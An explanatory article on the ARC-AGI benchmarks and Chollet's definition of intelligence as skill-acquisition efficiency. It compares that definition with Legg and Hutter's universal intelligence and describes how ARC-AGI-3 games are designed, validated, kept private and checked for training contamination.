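# Measuring AI reasoning on new tasks against human efficiency

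## What is measured when a machine faces a new task

In artificial intelligence (AI), a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers run different systems on the same tasks and compare the results. The usual score is accuracy, the share of tasks that a system gets right.

Accuracy alone may not distinguish someone who saw an exam beforehand from someone who reasoned through it. The same problem arises with AI systems because developers train them on very large amounts of text and code, which can include test questions or close copies of them. One response is to build benchmarks from novel tasks, whose rule or solution the system has not met in training and must work out during the test.

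One series of such benchmarks, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus for Artificial General Intelligence (ARC-AGI), has run since 2019. Its makers take artificial general intelligence to mean the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. François Chollet, who created the Keras neural network library, designed the series around the idea that intelligence is efficiency in acquiring new skills. He and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop founded the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that maintains the benchmarks and runs competitions on them.

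ARC-AGI has three versions. ARC-AGI-1 (2019) tests whether a solver, human or machine, can infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. ARC-AGI-2 (2025) keeps the grids but uses rules that take several steps or change with the context. ARC-AGI-3 (2026) tests whether a solver can learn an unfamiliar game by playing it.

### A grid puzzle

In each task from the first two versions of ARC-AGI, the solver sees several demonstration pairs, each with an input grid and the output grid that a hidden rule produces from it. The solver then gets one more input and has to draw the output. The grids measure at most 30 by 30 cells and use ten colours, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's technical paper on the third version.

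Here is an invented example, much smaller and easier than most real ones. B is blue, R is red, G is green and a dot is a black cell.

```
      Pair 1               Pair 2                  Pair 3
 input     output     input     output      input         output

B . . .   B . . .    . . . B   . . . B   B B B B B B   B B B B B B
B . . R   B R . .    . . . B   . . . B   . . . . . .   . . . . G .
B . . .   B . . .    R . . B   . . R B   . . . . . .   . . . . . .
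B . . .   B . . .    . . . B   . . . B   . . . . . .   . . . . . .


. . . . . .   . . . . . .


. . . . G .   . . . . . .
```

The first pair fits several rules. The red cell might move two cells to the left, move left until it reaches the blue line, or always go to the second column. In the second pair the red cell moves right and stops in the third column, which rules out "left" and "second column". The rule could still be that the loose cell moves two cells towards the blue line, or that it moves towards the line until it touches it. In the third pair the cell moves four cells before it stops against the line, so the second of these rules is the right one. That cell is also green, so the rule does not depend on the colour red.

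Now suppose the test input is a five-by-five grid with a blue line along the bottom. A red cell is at the top of the second column, and a green cell is in the third row of the fourth column. None of the demonstrations had two loose cells, so the solver has to extend the rule a little. The natural extension is that each cell drops until it rests on the line. The answer has both cells in the fourth row, with red in the second column and green in the fourth.

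*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work on the series, describes tasks with three to five demonstration pairs, two attempts for the solver and no partial credit. An answer with the green cell one row too high scores zero, the same as a blank grid.

The invented puzzle requires some idea of objects, lines, movement and contact, but no reading, arithmetic or general knowledge. The real tasks are also meant to rely only on core knowledge, the basic notions that people have from early childhood, such as objects, simple geometry and agents that pursue goals. A person and a machine can then start with roughly comparable prior knowledge, although the machine may also have practiced extensively on similar puzzles.

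### A game without instructions

The tasks in ARC-AGI-3 are small video games, which ARC Prize calls environments, and they come with no demonstration pairs. Each environment has a series of levels. A human player sees a square picture of 64 by 64 cells, each in one of 16 colours. A language model receives the same picture as a grid of numbers from 0 to 15, in the format that ARC Prize's *Game Schema* sets out.

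The player is told very little else. The prompt for AI systems opens with "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." The human testers got the same prompt, according to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, and nobody told either group they were taking an ARC-AGI test. The player has to work out what counts as winning. When ARC Prize launched the test, it promised "no instructions, no rules, and no stated goals" (*Announcing ARC-AGI-3*, 2026).

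ARC Prize's *Actions*, a page of the benchmark's documentation, lists five keys, an undo command and a click on a chosen cell, so a game has at most seven kinds of action, besides a reset command that restarts the level or the game. Four of the keys correspond loosely to up, down, left and right, and the fifth might rotate something in one game and pick something up in another. The player can see which controls the current game accepts, so most of the uncertainty is about what they do. If the game accepts clicks, the player also doesn't know which of the 4,096 cells respond to them.

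After each action, ARC Prize's software returns a new picture, or a short series of pictures if something on the screen is moving, and reports whether the game is in progress, won or lost. Nothing changes until the next action, so reacting quickly gives no advantage, and a player can think about a move for as long as the session allows.

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) describes three of the games, which became public in the summer of 2025. In ls20, the player moves around a map, changes a symbol until it matches another object, and brings it to that object. In vc33, the player shifts volume between objects until their levels reach certain heights, without controlling a character. In ft09, the player reproduces a pattern. Someone playing ls20 for the first time knows none of its rules and has to press keys to find out which shape responds, notice what alters the symbol, and guess that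 delivering a matching symbol ends the level. The game's name is a four-character code because a descriptive title might have given the goal away.

The first level of each game is deliberately easy, as a tutorial. Later levels combine what the player has learned so far, so someone who got through the opening by luck will usually get stuck further on.

A player uses some actions for exploration, which means probing the game to learn its rules, and the rest for execution, which means carrying out a plan once the rules are clear. Exploration can take far more actions than execution. The first level of the game vc33 takes fewer than five actions, but StochasticGoose, a program that won a 2025 contest on the preview games and is built around a small neural network, began vc33 with nearly 350 clicks that had no effect and only afterwards learned which cells it could usefully click.

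### What a solver can spend

Examples are one resource, and they include both the demonstrations in a grid puzzle and any similar puzzles the solver practised on beforehand. Every solver of a given puzzle sees the same demonstrations, so counting them doesn't distinguish one solver from another. Solvers can differ only in their practice puzzles, which are far harder for an outsider to count.

Only the interactive games have actions, and there the action count does distinguish between solvers. An action is an input that affects the state of the game. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper excludes whatever happens inside the system between inputs, such as reasoning steps or calls to a software tool, so a model that writes fifty pages of reasoning before pressing one key has used one action. The count therefore measures how much experience of the game a solver needed, not how much thought went into using that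 experience.

How much an AI system thinks about a task can be measured by the computation it uses while working on it, called test-time compute. This is separate from the computation used to train the system before the test. Test-time compute matters most for reasoning models, which are language models trained to produce a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. Users can set the maximum length of this chain in many of these models. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* shows a single reasoning model as several connected points, one for each level of reasoning effort. More effort typically raises the score at first and then adds less and less.

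Outsiders usually see computation as an amount of money, since companies charge for the use of their models. The standard figure is cost per task, which is the money spent on running the system divided by the number of tasks attempted. It excludes the cost of training. The figure for people is harder to interpret. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* calculates that its human testers received about $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses, and notes that most of this paid for their time and willingness to come. The energy a brain uses in the same period would cost a small fraction of a cent. It is debatable whether a machine's cost should be compared with the testers' pay or with the cost of that energy.

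A person's time on a task is easy to record. The average ARC-AGI-1 task takes a person about 30 seconds and the average ARC-AGI-2 task about 300 seconds, while the median attempt at an ARC-AGI-3 game in ARC Prize's tests lasted 7.4 minutes. Time is less informative about a machine's method, because it depends heavily on the hardware and on how busy the provider's servers are.

ARC-AGI-3 also treats risk as a resource, since an action in a game can cost the player a life or undo earlier progress. It combines data, time, computation and risk into a single count of actions, a choice its designers call opinionated. This count means the same thing for a person and a program, but a system can reach a top score with very few moves while using an enormous amount of computation for each. That is presumably why ARC Prize still plots every score against its cost.

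How much a model spends and how much it solves also depend on the harness, the software that feeds the model observations, keeps its memory and passes on its actions. A language model takes in and produces text, and it can take in only a limited amount at once. A single picture from an ARC-AGI-3 game has 4,096 cells, so a full record of a long game soon exceeds that limit, and the harness has to select which parts of the past the model sees again. In September 2026, ARC Prize reported best scores of 62.7% and 99.9% for the same OpenAI model in two harnesses.

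### Two systems with the same accuracy

Suppose that two systems attempt the same 100 interactive tasks and both solve the same 80 of them. All the figures here are invented.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 80 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Average actions on a solved task | 60 | 600 |
| Cost per task | $0.20 | $20 |
| Cost of the whole test | $20 | $2,000 |

The two systems are equally accurate, but System B cost a hundred times as much to run. It also needed ten times as many actions, which suggests that it tried many things that did not work. Accuracy alone does not show which system learns faster or which one a company could afford to run all day.

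The two differences need not go together. A program that presses keys almost at random can be very cheap to run and still use a huge number of actions. StochasticGoose finished 18 levels in the 2025 contest and took 255,964 actions over its games, or about 14,000 per finished level. A reasoning model can do the opposite, making few moves but using a lot of expensive computation before each one. ARC Prize makes a similar distinction between cost, which measures the computational resources a system used, and action count, which measures how much experience it required.

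It is still unclear whether 60 actions is a good result, because the task might need 5 actions or 500. A human baseline, which is the measured performance of people on the same tasks, provides a comparison. If people who solve these tasks take 30 actions on average, System A used twice as many and System B used twenty times as many. Researchers often express such a comparison as a fraction of the human result, which is called normalisation. Dividing the human count by the system's count gives 30/60, or 50%, for System A and 30/600, or 5%, for System B. ARC-AGI-3 builds its score from ratios of this kind, level by level, but with a steeper penalty for wasted actions.

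Efficiency cannot replace accuracy either. A third system that solved only the 5 easiest tasks, in 30 actions each, would have a ratio of 100% on everything it solved but would still be the weakest of the three. The ARC-AGI-3 score therefore gives no credit for a level that the system fails to complete.

A normalised score also depends on the human baseline. If the testers had been keen puzzle players who needed only 15 actions, System A would have scored 25% instead of 50% for the same actions. ARC Prize has already changed its baseline once, from the second-best player on each level to the median player, after it found that a single lucky run could set a standard that skilled play could not reach.

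## Intelligence defined as efficiency in acquiring skills

In 1973 the psychologist Allen Newell described chess as a game that involves planning, evaluation, memory and several kinds of learning. Many researchers at the time expected that a machine able to beat the best players would need those abilities. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 by searching through possible moves, and it could play nothing but chess. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) uses the episode to show how judging intelligence by skill can mislead researchers.

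A person's skill at a task is good evidence of a general ability to learn. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong player must have learned it, and someone who can learn chess can usually learn many other things. A machine can reach the same level at chess without that general ability.

### How developers can buy skill

Chollet describes two ways to give a machine skill without giving it any ability to handle new problems.

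One is prior knowledge. If a programmer studies a type of IQ question, works out the method and writes it as code, the program will answer such questions correctly, but the intelligence involved was the programmer's. Nobody would expect the program to handle a different type of question.

The other is training data. A program could store a huge table of game situations, each with a good move, and respond to any new situation by looking up the closest one. Since developers can generate as much play as they like, such a program could become good at any video game. More data would fill in the table, but the program would still be unable to handle situations very different from those in it. A real example is OpenAI Five, which OpenAI trained on 45,000 years of play of the video game Dota 2. It beat top human players, though only in a restricted version with 16 of the game's more than 100 characters.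 Within days of its public release, players below champion level had found strategies that beat it reliably.

High skill at a known task is weak evidence of a machine's intelligence unless we know what knowledge and experience produced it. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns its starting knowledge and experience into skill at tasks it was not prepared for. If two systems start with the same knowledge and get the same amount of practice, the more intelligent one ends up more skilled. He does not claim this is the only valid definition, but he wanted one that researchers could use to compare systems and decide what to build.

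### The formula

Chollet separates the learner, which he calls the intelligent system, from the skill program it produces. The system practises a task during a training phase, and the skill program is a frozen version of what it can then do on that task. An evaluation phase tests the skill program on new situations. For example, a method for training neural networks would be an intelligent system, and a finished network that plays one game would be a skill program.

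Chollet measures knowledge, practice and difficulty as information so that they share one scale. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of symbols, which he calls algorithmic complexity and writes as H, is the length of the shortest program that outputs the string. A trillion zeros have low complexity because a short loop can print them, while a long irregular string has high complexity because the program has to contain nearly the whole string. H(a | b) is the length of the shortest program that outputs a when given b as input, so it is small if b contains most of the information in a.

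With some subscripts dropped, the formula for a system's intelligence I is:

```
I = average over tasks T in the scope of

      [ ω · θ · sum over curricula C of  p(C) · GD / (P + E) ]
```

| Symbol | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| scope | Scope of tasks | The range of tasks over which we compare systems |
| θ | Skill threshold | The score at which a task counts as solved |
| ω | Task value | How much the evaluator cares about reaching that score on this task |
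| C | Curriculum | One possible course of training that gets the system to the threshold |
| p(C) | Probability | How likely that course of training is |
| GD | Generalisation difficulty | The share of the solution that neither the starting system nor the training supplies |
| P | Priors | The share of the solution already present in the system before training |
| E | Experience | The relevant new information that training offers, relative to the length of the solution |

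The formula divides the part of the solution that the system had to work out for itself by all the information it had about the task, from its design and from practice. The result is weighted by how likely the system is to reach the threshold and by how much reaching it is worth, then averaged over the tasks. The sum includes only the courses of training that succeed, so a learner that succeeds half the time scores lower than one that always succeeds.

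Call the shortest skill program that reaches the threshold in evaluation the "solution", and the shortest program that performs perfectly during training the "training solution". The three main quantities are then:

```
GD = H(solution | training solution, starting system) / H(solution)

P  = [ H(solution) − H(solution | starting system) ] / H(solution)

E  = sum over training steps of
     [ H(solution | system) − H(solution | system, data from this step) ]
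     / H(solution)
```

Generalisation difficulty is the least familiar of these. Suppose that a learner has to label points on a line as true or false, and that it has seen −0.75 labelled false and 0.15 labelled true. About the shortest rule that fits is "true if the number is above zero". The next point is −0.1, and its label is true, so the rule fails. A program that stores both old points and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right, although it takes more space to write down. The simplest rule for the past was not enough for the future, and GD measures how much was missing. (Chollet's prose calls GD the share of the solution that the training solution explains. His formula gives the share it leaves unexplained, and that reading fits his remark that GD is zero when the training solution already suffices.)

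Priors include only knowledge relevant to the task. Even extensive knowledge of Roman history, for example, barely lowers a system's measured efficiency at learning a card game.

Experience excludes noise and anything the learner has already learned. If a fast learner picks up all it needs in the first ten of a hundred training steps, only those ten count as its experience, while all hundred count for a slow learner that needs them.

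### Two learners with equal skill

In an invented example, the shortest good solution to a card game is 100 bits long. Learners A and B each start with 20 of those bits. Ten practice games together contain another 30. The remaining 50 never come up in practice, so each learner has to work them out by generalising.

System A learns the information in the ten games in one pass. System B forgets so much that it needs ten passes, and on each pass the games again contain 30 bits that it lacks. Both then reach the same threshold. System C also reaches that threshold, because its developer wrote the whole solution into it. The value of the task, the threshold and the probability of success are set to 1 for all three systems.

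| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice games | 10 | 100 | 0 |
| Priors (P) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Experience (E) | 0.3 | 3.0 | 0 |
| Generalisation difficulty (GD) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| GD / (P + E) | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0 |

A, B and C would all score the same on a test of skill. On Chollet's measure, A scores about six times as high as B. The ratio is less than ten because both started with the same 20 bits, which count in the denominator. C scores zero, however well it plays, because it had nothing left to work out.

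### New to the system, or new to its developers as well

The 50 missing bits can be close to what a learner has practised or far from it, so Chollet distinguishes degrees of generalisation. A program that plays noughts and crosses by checking every possible board does not generalise, since nothing about the game is uncertain. Local generalisation means handling new cases of a familiar task, as when a classifier trained on photos of cats and dogs labels a new photo. Broad generalisation covers a wide family of related tasks, including situations the designers could not have foreseen, as with a robot that can walk into a random kitchen and make coffee. Extreme generalisation extends to entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones. In 2019 he knew of no example outside biology. He designed the first ARC benchmark to test only broad generalisation, although the word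 "general" in its later name might suggest more.

Chollet also distinguishes system-centric generalisation, which is success in situations that are new to the system, from developer-aware generalisation, which requires the situations to be new to the developers as well. Suppose an engineer studies a thousand photos and writes rules by hand to classify them. Every photo is new to the finished program, but the engineer knew what the photos would look like, so the program's success is only system-centric generalisation.

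CoinRun, a video-game benchmark, is one of many tests that look novel. It tests AI systems on levels they have not played, but developers have the program that generates the levels, so they know what kind of level to expect and can produce as many practice levels as they want. Chollet therefore counts success on CoinRun as local generalisation. His formula accounts for this by measuring generalisation difficulty (GD) relative to the starting system. Whatever a developer builds in raises the value for priors (P) and lowers GD.

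People do well by both standards. They adapt quickly to situations that are new to them, and they also cope with situations that no human faced during the species' evolution. In this comparison, evolution corresponds to the developer of an AI system.

In 2019, Chollet thought that the neural networks of the time were capable only of local generalisation, much like a large look-up table, though he allowed that later methods might do better. He has since revised this view, and in *ARC Prize 2025* he, Knoop and colleagues (2026) credit reasoning models with some fluid intelligence, the ability to deal with unfamiliar problems. They add that how well these models reason still depends on how much they know about the domain, in a way that human reasoning does not.

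### Why nobody can compute the score

No program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every string. To show that a program is the shortest that produces a string, you would have to rule out all the shorter ones. Some of those run for a very long time without producing anything, and there is no general way to tell whether they will ever stop. Any program that produces the string gives an upper limit on its complexity, but a shorter one might exist.

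GD, P and E all depend on this quantity. The formula also requires summing over every successful course of training and averaging over a set of tasks that may be infinite. Chollet offers the formula as a guide to what a test should control for, and hopes researchers will find computable approximations.

The benchmarks follow this definition only loosely. An ARC-AGI-1 score is the share of tasks solved, with every task weighted equally. The designers measure neither priors nor earlier practice on similar puzzles. They rely on shared core knowledge and on the demonstrations, 3.3 per task on average in the original set, to keep solvers comparable. Chollet listed the lack of any measure of generalisation difficulty among the benchmark's weaknesses, and planned to estimate that difficulty from how well people did on each task. The tasks are supposed to make high accuracy hard to reach through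 extra prior knowledge or practice. If developers reach it that way anyway, the score no longer indicates much about efficiency.

In the same paper he suggested a test closer to the formula, in which a solver could ask for new examples of a task and get feedback on its answers until it was reliably right. Its score would depend on how much feedback it had needed. ARC-AGI-3 comes nearer to this because it counts actions, but an action count is not the same as E, since it includes actions that reveal nothing and so add no experience in the formula.

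The formula also has no term for computation, time, energy or risk, though Chollet mentions all four as possible additions. Vahdati and colleagues describe computational cost as part of capability in the ARC benchmarks, so in this respect the benchmarks have gone beyond the 2019 definition.

### Universal intelligence

A rival definition starts from the same mathematics and puts no price on resources. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment is anything that takes in actions and returns observations and rewards. One of their examples is a game in which the player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. The formula is:

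```
Υ(π) = sum over all computable environments μ of  2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)
```

Here π is the agent, V is the total reward it can expect in environment μ, which is at most 1, and K is again Kolmogorov complexity. Each extra bit in an environment's shortest description halves its weight, so an environment that takes ten more bits to describe counts about a thousandth as much. The result is effectively a weighted average of reward across environments.

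Deep Blue would get a very low score because it fails in nearly every environment except chess. Even a crude agent that keeps a table of which actions have worked well would score higher. AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every possible environment and every possible future before it acts, would get the highest score, but no computer could run it.

Legg and Hutter regard limits on resources as "either superfluous, or wrong" in a definition of intelligence. They argue that there is no need to mention limited computation if computation is always limited. And if someone discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to deny that the machines built with it were intelligent. They still consider efficiency an important goal for engineers.

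Their measure does reward fast learning, since an agent that takes a long time to understand an environment will usually miss rewards along the way. The larger difference from Chollet's measure is that theirs does not penalize prior knowledge. Learner A and system C from the card game would both get credit for their winnings, and C would probably score slightly higher because it plays well from the start.

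The weighting by simplicity is open to dispute. Legg and Hutter defend it with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. For example, people asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 say 10, even though a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58 as the next. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) agrees with linking intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects this appeal to Occam's razor. Chollet's example of points on a line gives one reason for caution, since the simplest rule that fitted the past cases was wrong about the next one.

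Universal intelligence cannot be computed exactly either. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) call it "only asymptotically computable", which means that a calculation can keep getting closer to the true value but may never reach it. They note that this makes it hard to build a practical test.

### Objections to the efficiency definition

Legg and Hutter wanted a scale that could include people, dogs, flies and chatbots without treating humans as special. By comparison, a measure built around human tasks and human starting knowledge looks narrow, and it could miss a capable system very unlike humans.

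Chollet replies that no intelligence is general in an absolute sense, ours included. He compares intelligence to physical fitness. People who run well also tend to swim and jump well, so it makes sense to speak of general fitness, but even the fittest person could not survive on the surface of Venus. Human thinking has similar limits. People are very good at finding a short route through a small number of points on a map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than the simple rule of always going to the farthest point. Any measure therefore has to choose a range of tasks, and he thinks the tasks relevant to humans are the only range we can meaningfully assess at present.

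This is a fair answer to the demand for a neutral scale, because the alternative isn't fully neutral either. Legg and Hutter concede that the ranking of two agents can depend on which computer is used to define complexity. But this answer limits what the benchmarks can show. They measure a human-like form of intelligence, and even the assumptions behind that are uncertain, since psychologists have not settled exactly what knowledge people are born with.

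Another objection is that what a system can do matters more than the resources it uses. Legg and Hutter point out that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call it more intelligent than the person just because its brain was smaller. This is a good argument against treating cost per task as a measure of intelligence, but it doesn't affect Chollet's formula, which penalizes a system for the information it uses, not for its brain size or computation.

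Their other example is a machine with a gigantic table of ready-made answers. They say it would count as highly intelligent if it succeeded across a wide range of environments, and that they "simply do not care" how it managed this. Chollet accepts that skill is the right measure when people want only the specified task done, but he is concerned with situations that no designer planned for. He cites work on self-driving cars in which 30 million training situations were not enough for a model to learn to drive by plain imitation.

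The two sides are partly interested in different things. How software learned to process invoices matters to someone who wants to know how it will handle unfamiliar work next year, but not to a company that just needs its invoices processed. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, takes a middle position: intelligence in the everyday sense probably doesn't reduce to efficiency in acquiring skills, but it is hard to deny that this efficiency is one manifestation of it. That seems right, and it is enough for the benchmarks to be useful.

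A third complaint is that a single number hides differences between abilities. One system might learn navigation games quickly and fail at anything involving hidden rules, while another does the reverse, and both could have the same average. Psychologists can defend a single score for people because those who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. This may not hold for machines. Legg and Hutter themselves warn that a computer could get a respectable IQ score with a collection of specialised programs and be almost useless outside the test.

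Chollet suggests looking beyond the final figure to what range of tasks a system can learn, how high its skill can go, what it knew at the start and what training suits it best. He adds that efficiency is only worth comparing between systems that reach a similar level of skill. The benchmarks reflect only part of this advice. *ARC-AGI-3* names four components of the ability it tests (exploration, modelling, setting goals, and planning and execution) but combines them into one score. Finding out which component failed requires looking at the recordings of the games.

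### What ARC Prize means by AGI

Chollet and colleagues describe Chollet's 2019 idea of AGI as a system that can efficiently acquire new skills and solve problems that nobody designed or trained it for. This description doesn't specify how many skills the system must be able to acquire, or how efficiently. *ARC-AGI-3* uses humans as the standard for both, defining AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

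This definition is demanding. A system that could do every human job, but needed a thousand times as much practice as a person to learn each one, would not qualify, though many people would call it AGI. The word "any" also means that a system does not qualify if people can learn even one skill that it cannot.

A benchmark covers only a small sample of what people can learn, so it can show that a system falls short of AGI but not that it has reached it. ARC Prize considers ARC-AGI-3 beaten when a system matches or exceeds human action efficiency, on average, in private games that it sees for the first time. That would be evidence about only one kind of game. Averaging also lets good results in some games make up for a poor result in another, which the definition of AGI does not allow.

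The definition does not name a unit of efficiency, so the same system could meet it if we count actions and fail it if we count computation. It also omits prior knowledge, which is one of the two terms in the denominator of the 2019 formula. This omission is significant for language models, which have read far more than any person before the test begins. Researchers disagree about whether that reading should count as experience.

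Because the definition compares machines with people, ARC Prize says it aims to measure the remaining gap between them, and it expects to need new benchmarks as that gap changes. AI systems may match people in accuracy and efficiency at different times. In January 2026, Chollet and colleagues judged that reaching the accuracy target on the grid puzzles of the first two versions was mainly an engineering problem, but that closing the efficiency gap would still require new scientific ideas.

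## How tasks are made new and kept new

The ARC benchmarks' designers try to control a solver's prior knowledge and practice through the tasks, because the benchmarks do not measure either. A task should need no more knowledge than a small child has, and nobody should have been able to practise it beforehand.

### Core knowledge

The idea of core knowledge comes from developmental psychology. Elizabeth Spelke and Katherine Kinzler proposed that human thinking rests on a few basic systems. *Multimodal Reasoning to Solve the ARC-AGI Challenge*, by omseeth, lists these as objects and their mechanics, goal-directed agents, number and order, and space and geometry. According to Chollet and colleagues, children typically have these notions before age four, and all people share them.

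The designers of ARC-AGI-3 turned this into a list of what a game may require. A player may need to know that an object still exists when something hides it, that shapes can be symmetrical or have an inside and an outside, that things fall and bounce, and that some things on the screen pursue goals. The games may not contain letters, numerals or recognisable pictures of things like flowers and keys, or rely on conventions such as green meaning "go". The grid puzzles may involve quantity, and a rule might be to keep the colour with the most cells, but no puzzle requires reading numerals.

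These bans keep the comparison fair. A person from a place without traffic lights would be at a disadvantage in a game that used their colours, while a language model has read about traffic lights many thousands of times and could recall what green means without learning anything from the game.

The bans cover only what appears on the screen, so players can still use what they already know. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, a review of how two models played, gives "key combinations" as the correct idea for the game ls20. Nothing in ls20 looks like a key, but an adult who has used a combination lock would probably get the idea sooner than a four-year-old.

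The ban on numerals also doesn't fully hold for language models, which usually receive a grid as rows of digits, with 3 for green and 6 for magenta, for example. The digits are only labels, but a model can sort them or do arithmetic with them, which a person looking at colours cannot do.

### Rules that a computer can find by trial and error

*ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the technical paper on the benchmark's second version, describes the first version as a test of solving novel problems "independent of extensive prior experience". People wrote every task by hand and gave each its own logic, so stored answers would be useless. Each task also comes with only a handful of demonstrations, too few for the usual kind of machine learning, which needs many examples of each thing it learns.

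The first contest, held in 2020 on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions, exposed a weakness in this design. The winner among 913 teams solved about 20% of the private tasks by brute-force program search. In this method, a programmer writes a library of basic grid operations, such as mirroring, cropping or changing a colour. The computer tries the operations alone and in combination, keeps any combination that turns every demonstration input into the right output, and applies it to the test input.

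A library of 100 operations gives 10,000 two-step programs and a million three-step programs, which a computer can check quickly. A short rule can therefore be new to everyone and still be found by little more than trial and error. Most of the insight comes from the programmer who chose the operations. Similar search programs dominated work on ARC-AGI-1 for the next three years.

Longer rules are a natural defence, since the same library gives a trillion six-step programs. ARC-AGI-2 kept the grids but made solvers combine several rules, apply them in sequence or adjust them to the context. Some of its tasks also use symbols whose meaning the solver must infer from the demonstrations. In an invented example, a small shape with two holes beside a blue patch might mean that every object with two holes should turn blue. This doesn't break the ban on cultural symbols, because the task itself supplies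 the meaning. When ARC Prize (2025) launched ARC-AGI-2, it showed tasks of this type that at least two people had solved and no leading AI system had.

Longer rules increase the computation that blind search needs, but they are less of an obstacle to a system that has already practised on thousands of similar combinations.

### Checking a new game

ARC Prize set up its own game studio to make ARC-AGI-3. For each game, a developer wrote a description for colleagues to review, built a prototype and tested it with the team. The developer then sent the game to outside testers, at least two of whom had to finish it. Thinking of new games was often harder than programming them. The testers tried 414 candidate games, and the finished benchmark has 135.

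*ARC-AGI-3* describes a practical test of whether two games differ enough. The studio checked whether a single program could solve both games in at most half the combined length of two separate solutions. If so, the games were probably too similar. For example, two games with 500-line solutions would probably be too similar if one program of 500 lines or fewer could solve both.

This test is lenient. A program that solves both games also solves each one, so it cannot be shorter than the shortest solution to the harder game. If both separate solutions were as short as possible, the shared program could reach the 50% mark only if they were equally long and the second game added no length. Real programs contain some waste, so the test may flag a few other pairs, but it mainly detects near-duplicates. It also compares the studio's games only with one another. Keeping them unlike existing video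 games seems to have depended on the designers' judgement.

Other checks were meant to find games that a player could win by luck. Software first pressed keys at random for up to 50,000 actions and was not supposed to win any level. It then played for a million actions, and the game passed only if the software beat no level after the first. Another million-action run covered all the levels and was also used to find crashes and other rare faults.

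The studio also mapped each level as a network in which every point is an arrangement of the game and every action leads from one point to another. When two routes lead to the same arrangement, the software merges them. It can then use the network to calculate, or at least bound, the chance that a random player will win. The studio set the maximum at one win in 10,000 tries.

That rules out winning by pure chance but not by systematic search. Blind Squirrel, the program that came second in the 2025 preview contest, built a similar map of states as it played and scored 6.71% on games it had not seen. A program that remembers what it has tried can do much better than one that acts at random, which is one reason for ARC-AGI-3 to count actions.

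### An opening level that luck can win

*ARC-AGI-3* also shows a map of the first level of ls20. A random player wins that level once in 355 tries, about 28 times as often as the limit permits.

The most likely explanation is that the limit was not meant to apply to opening levels. These levels are tutorials, and the designers accept that a random player will sometimes complete one. The first million-action check explicitly exempts them.

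However, *ARC-AGI-3* states both the 1-in-10,000 limit and the 50,000-action check without this exception. If a try at the first level of ls20 lasted 100 actions, a random player would get 500 tries in 50,000 actions and would have about a 76% chance of winning at least once. The game may also not have gone through some of the checks because it is older and was already public in the summer of 2025. The discrepancy doesn't affect official scores, because ls20 belongs to the public set and ARC Prize uses only private games for those scores.

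### Keeping tasks secret

A task stops being new once a developer can train on it, so the ARC benchmarks withhold most of their test material. ARC-AGI-3 divides its games into three sets.

| Set | Games | Who can see them | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 25 | Everyone | Showing what the games are like |
| Semi-private | 55 | Companies whose models ARC Prize tests | Official scores for commercial models |
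| Fully private | 55 | A very small number of partners | The ARC Prize competition |

The semi-private set exists because commercial models run on their owners' computers. To test one, ARC Prize has to send it the tasks, and the company could in principle keep a copy. ARC Prize therefore requires the company to agree not to keep any data, and it does not give the model web search, which might also leak tasks. It accepts that some material may still leak over time. Its other main defence is to release a new version of the benchmark about once a year.

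This policy kept at least one important model off the leaderboard for a time. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it required all users to let it keep their prompts and the model's outputs for 30 days. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, reports that ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests on those terms and said it would publish results if it could test the model without handing over the questions. A secret test can therefore cover a commercial model only if the company agrees not to keep the questions, and ARC Prize has no obvious way to check that the company has complied.

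### Signs of contamination

Training on the public tasks is legitimate. ARC-AGI-1 came with a public training set, partly to expose solvers to the core knowledge they would need. OpenAI trained o3 on that set before the model's record result in December 2024, as Chollet says in a post quoted by Willison (2024). Contamination becomes a problem when a model is so familiar with the material that a private task is no longer really new to it.

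The best-known sign of this comes from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. ARC Prize gave the model grids of digits with a prompt that mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor colours. The model's reasoning included "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid." ARC assigns those colours to 3 and 6, and nothing about a grid of digits would suggest them.

This is strong evidence that Gemini's training data included ARC material, but little evidence that it included the private tasks, since a model could learn the same colour code from the public ones. Chollet and colleagues treat the remark as evidence of a wider problem. They assert that models are now overfitted to ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, meaning that heavy training on similar public material has prepared them for the private tasks. They judge that this helps models solve the puzzles, but they could not measure how much it helped or determine whether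 any developer had intended it.

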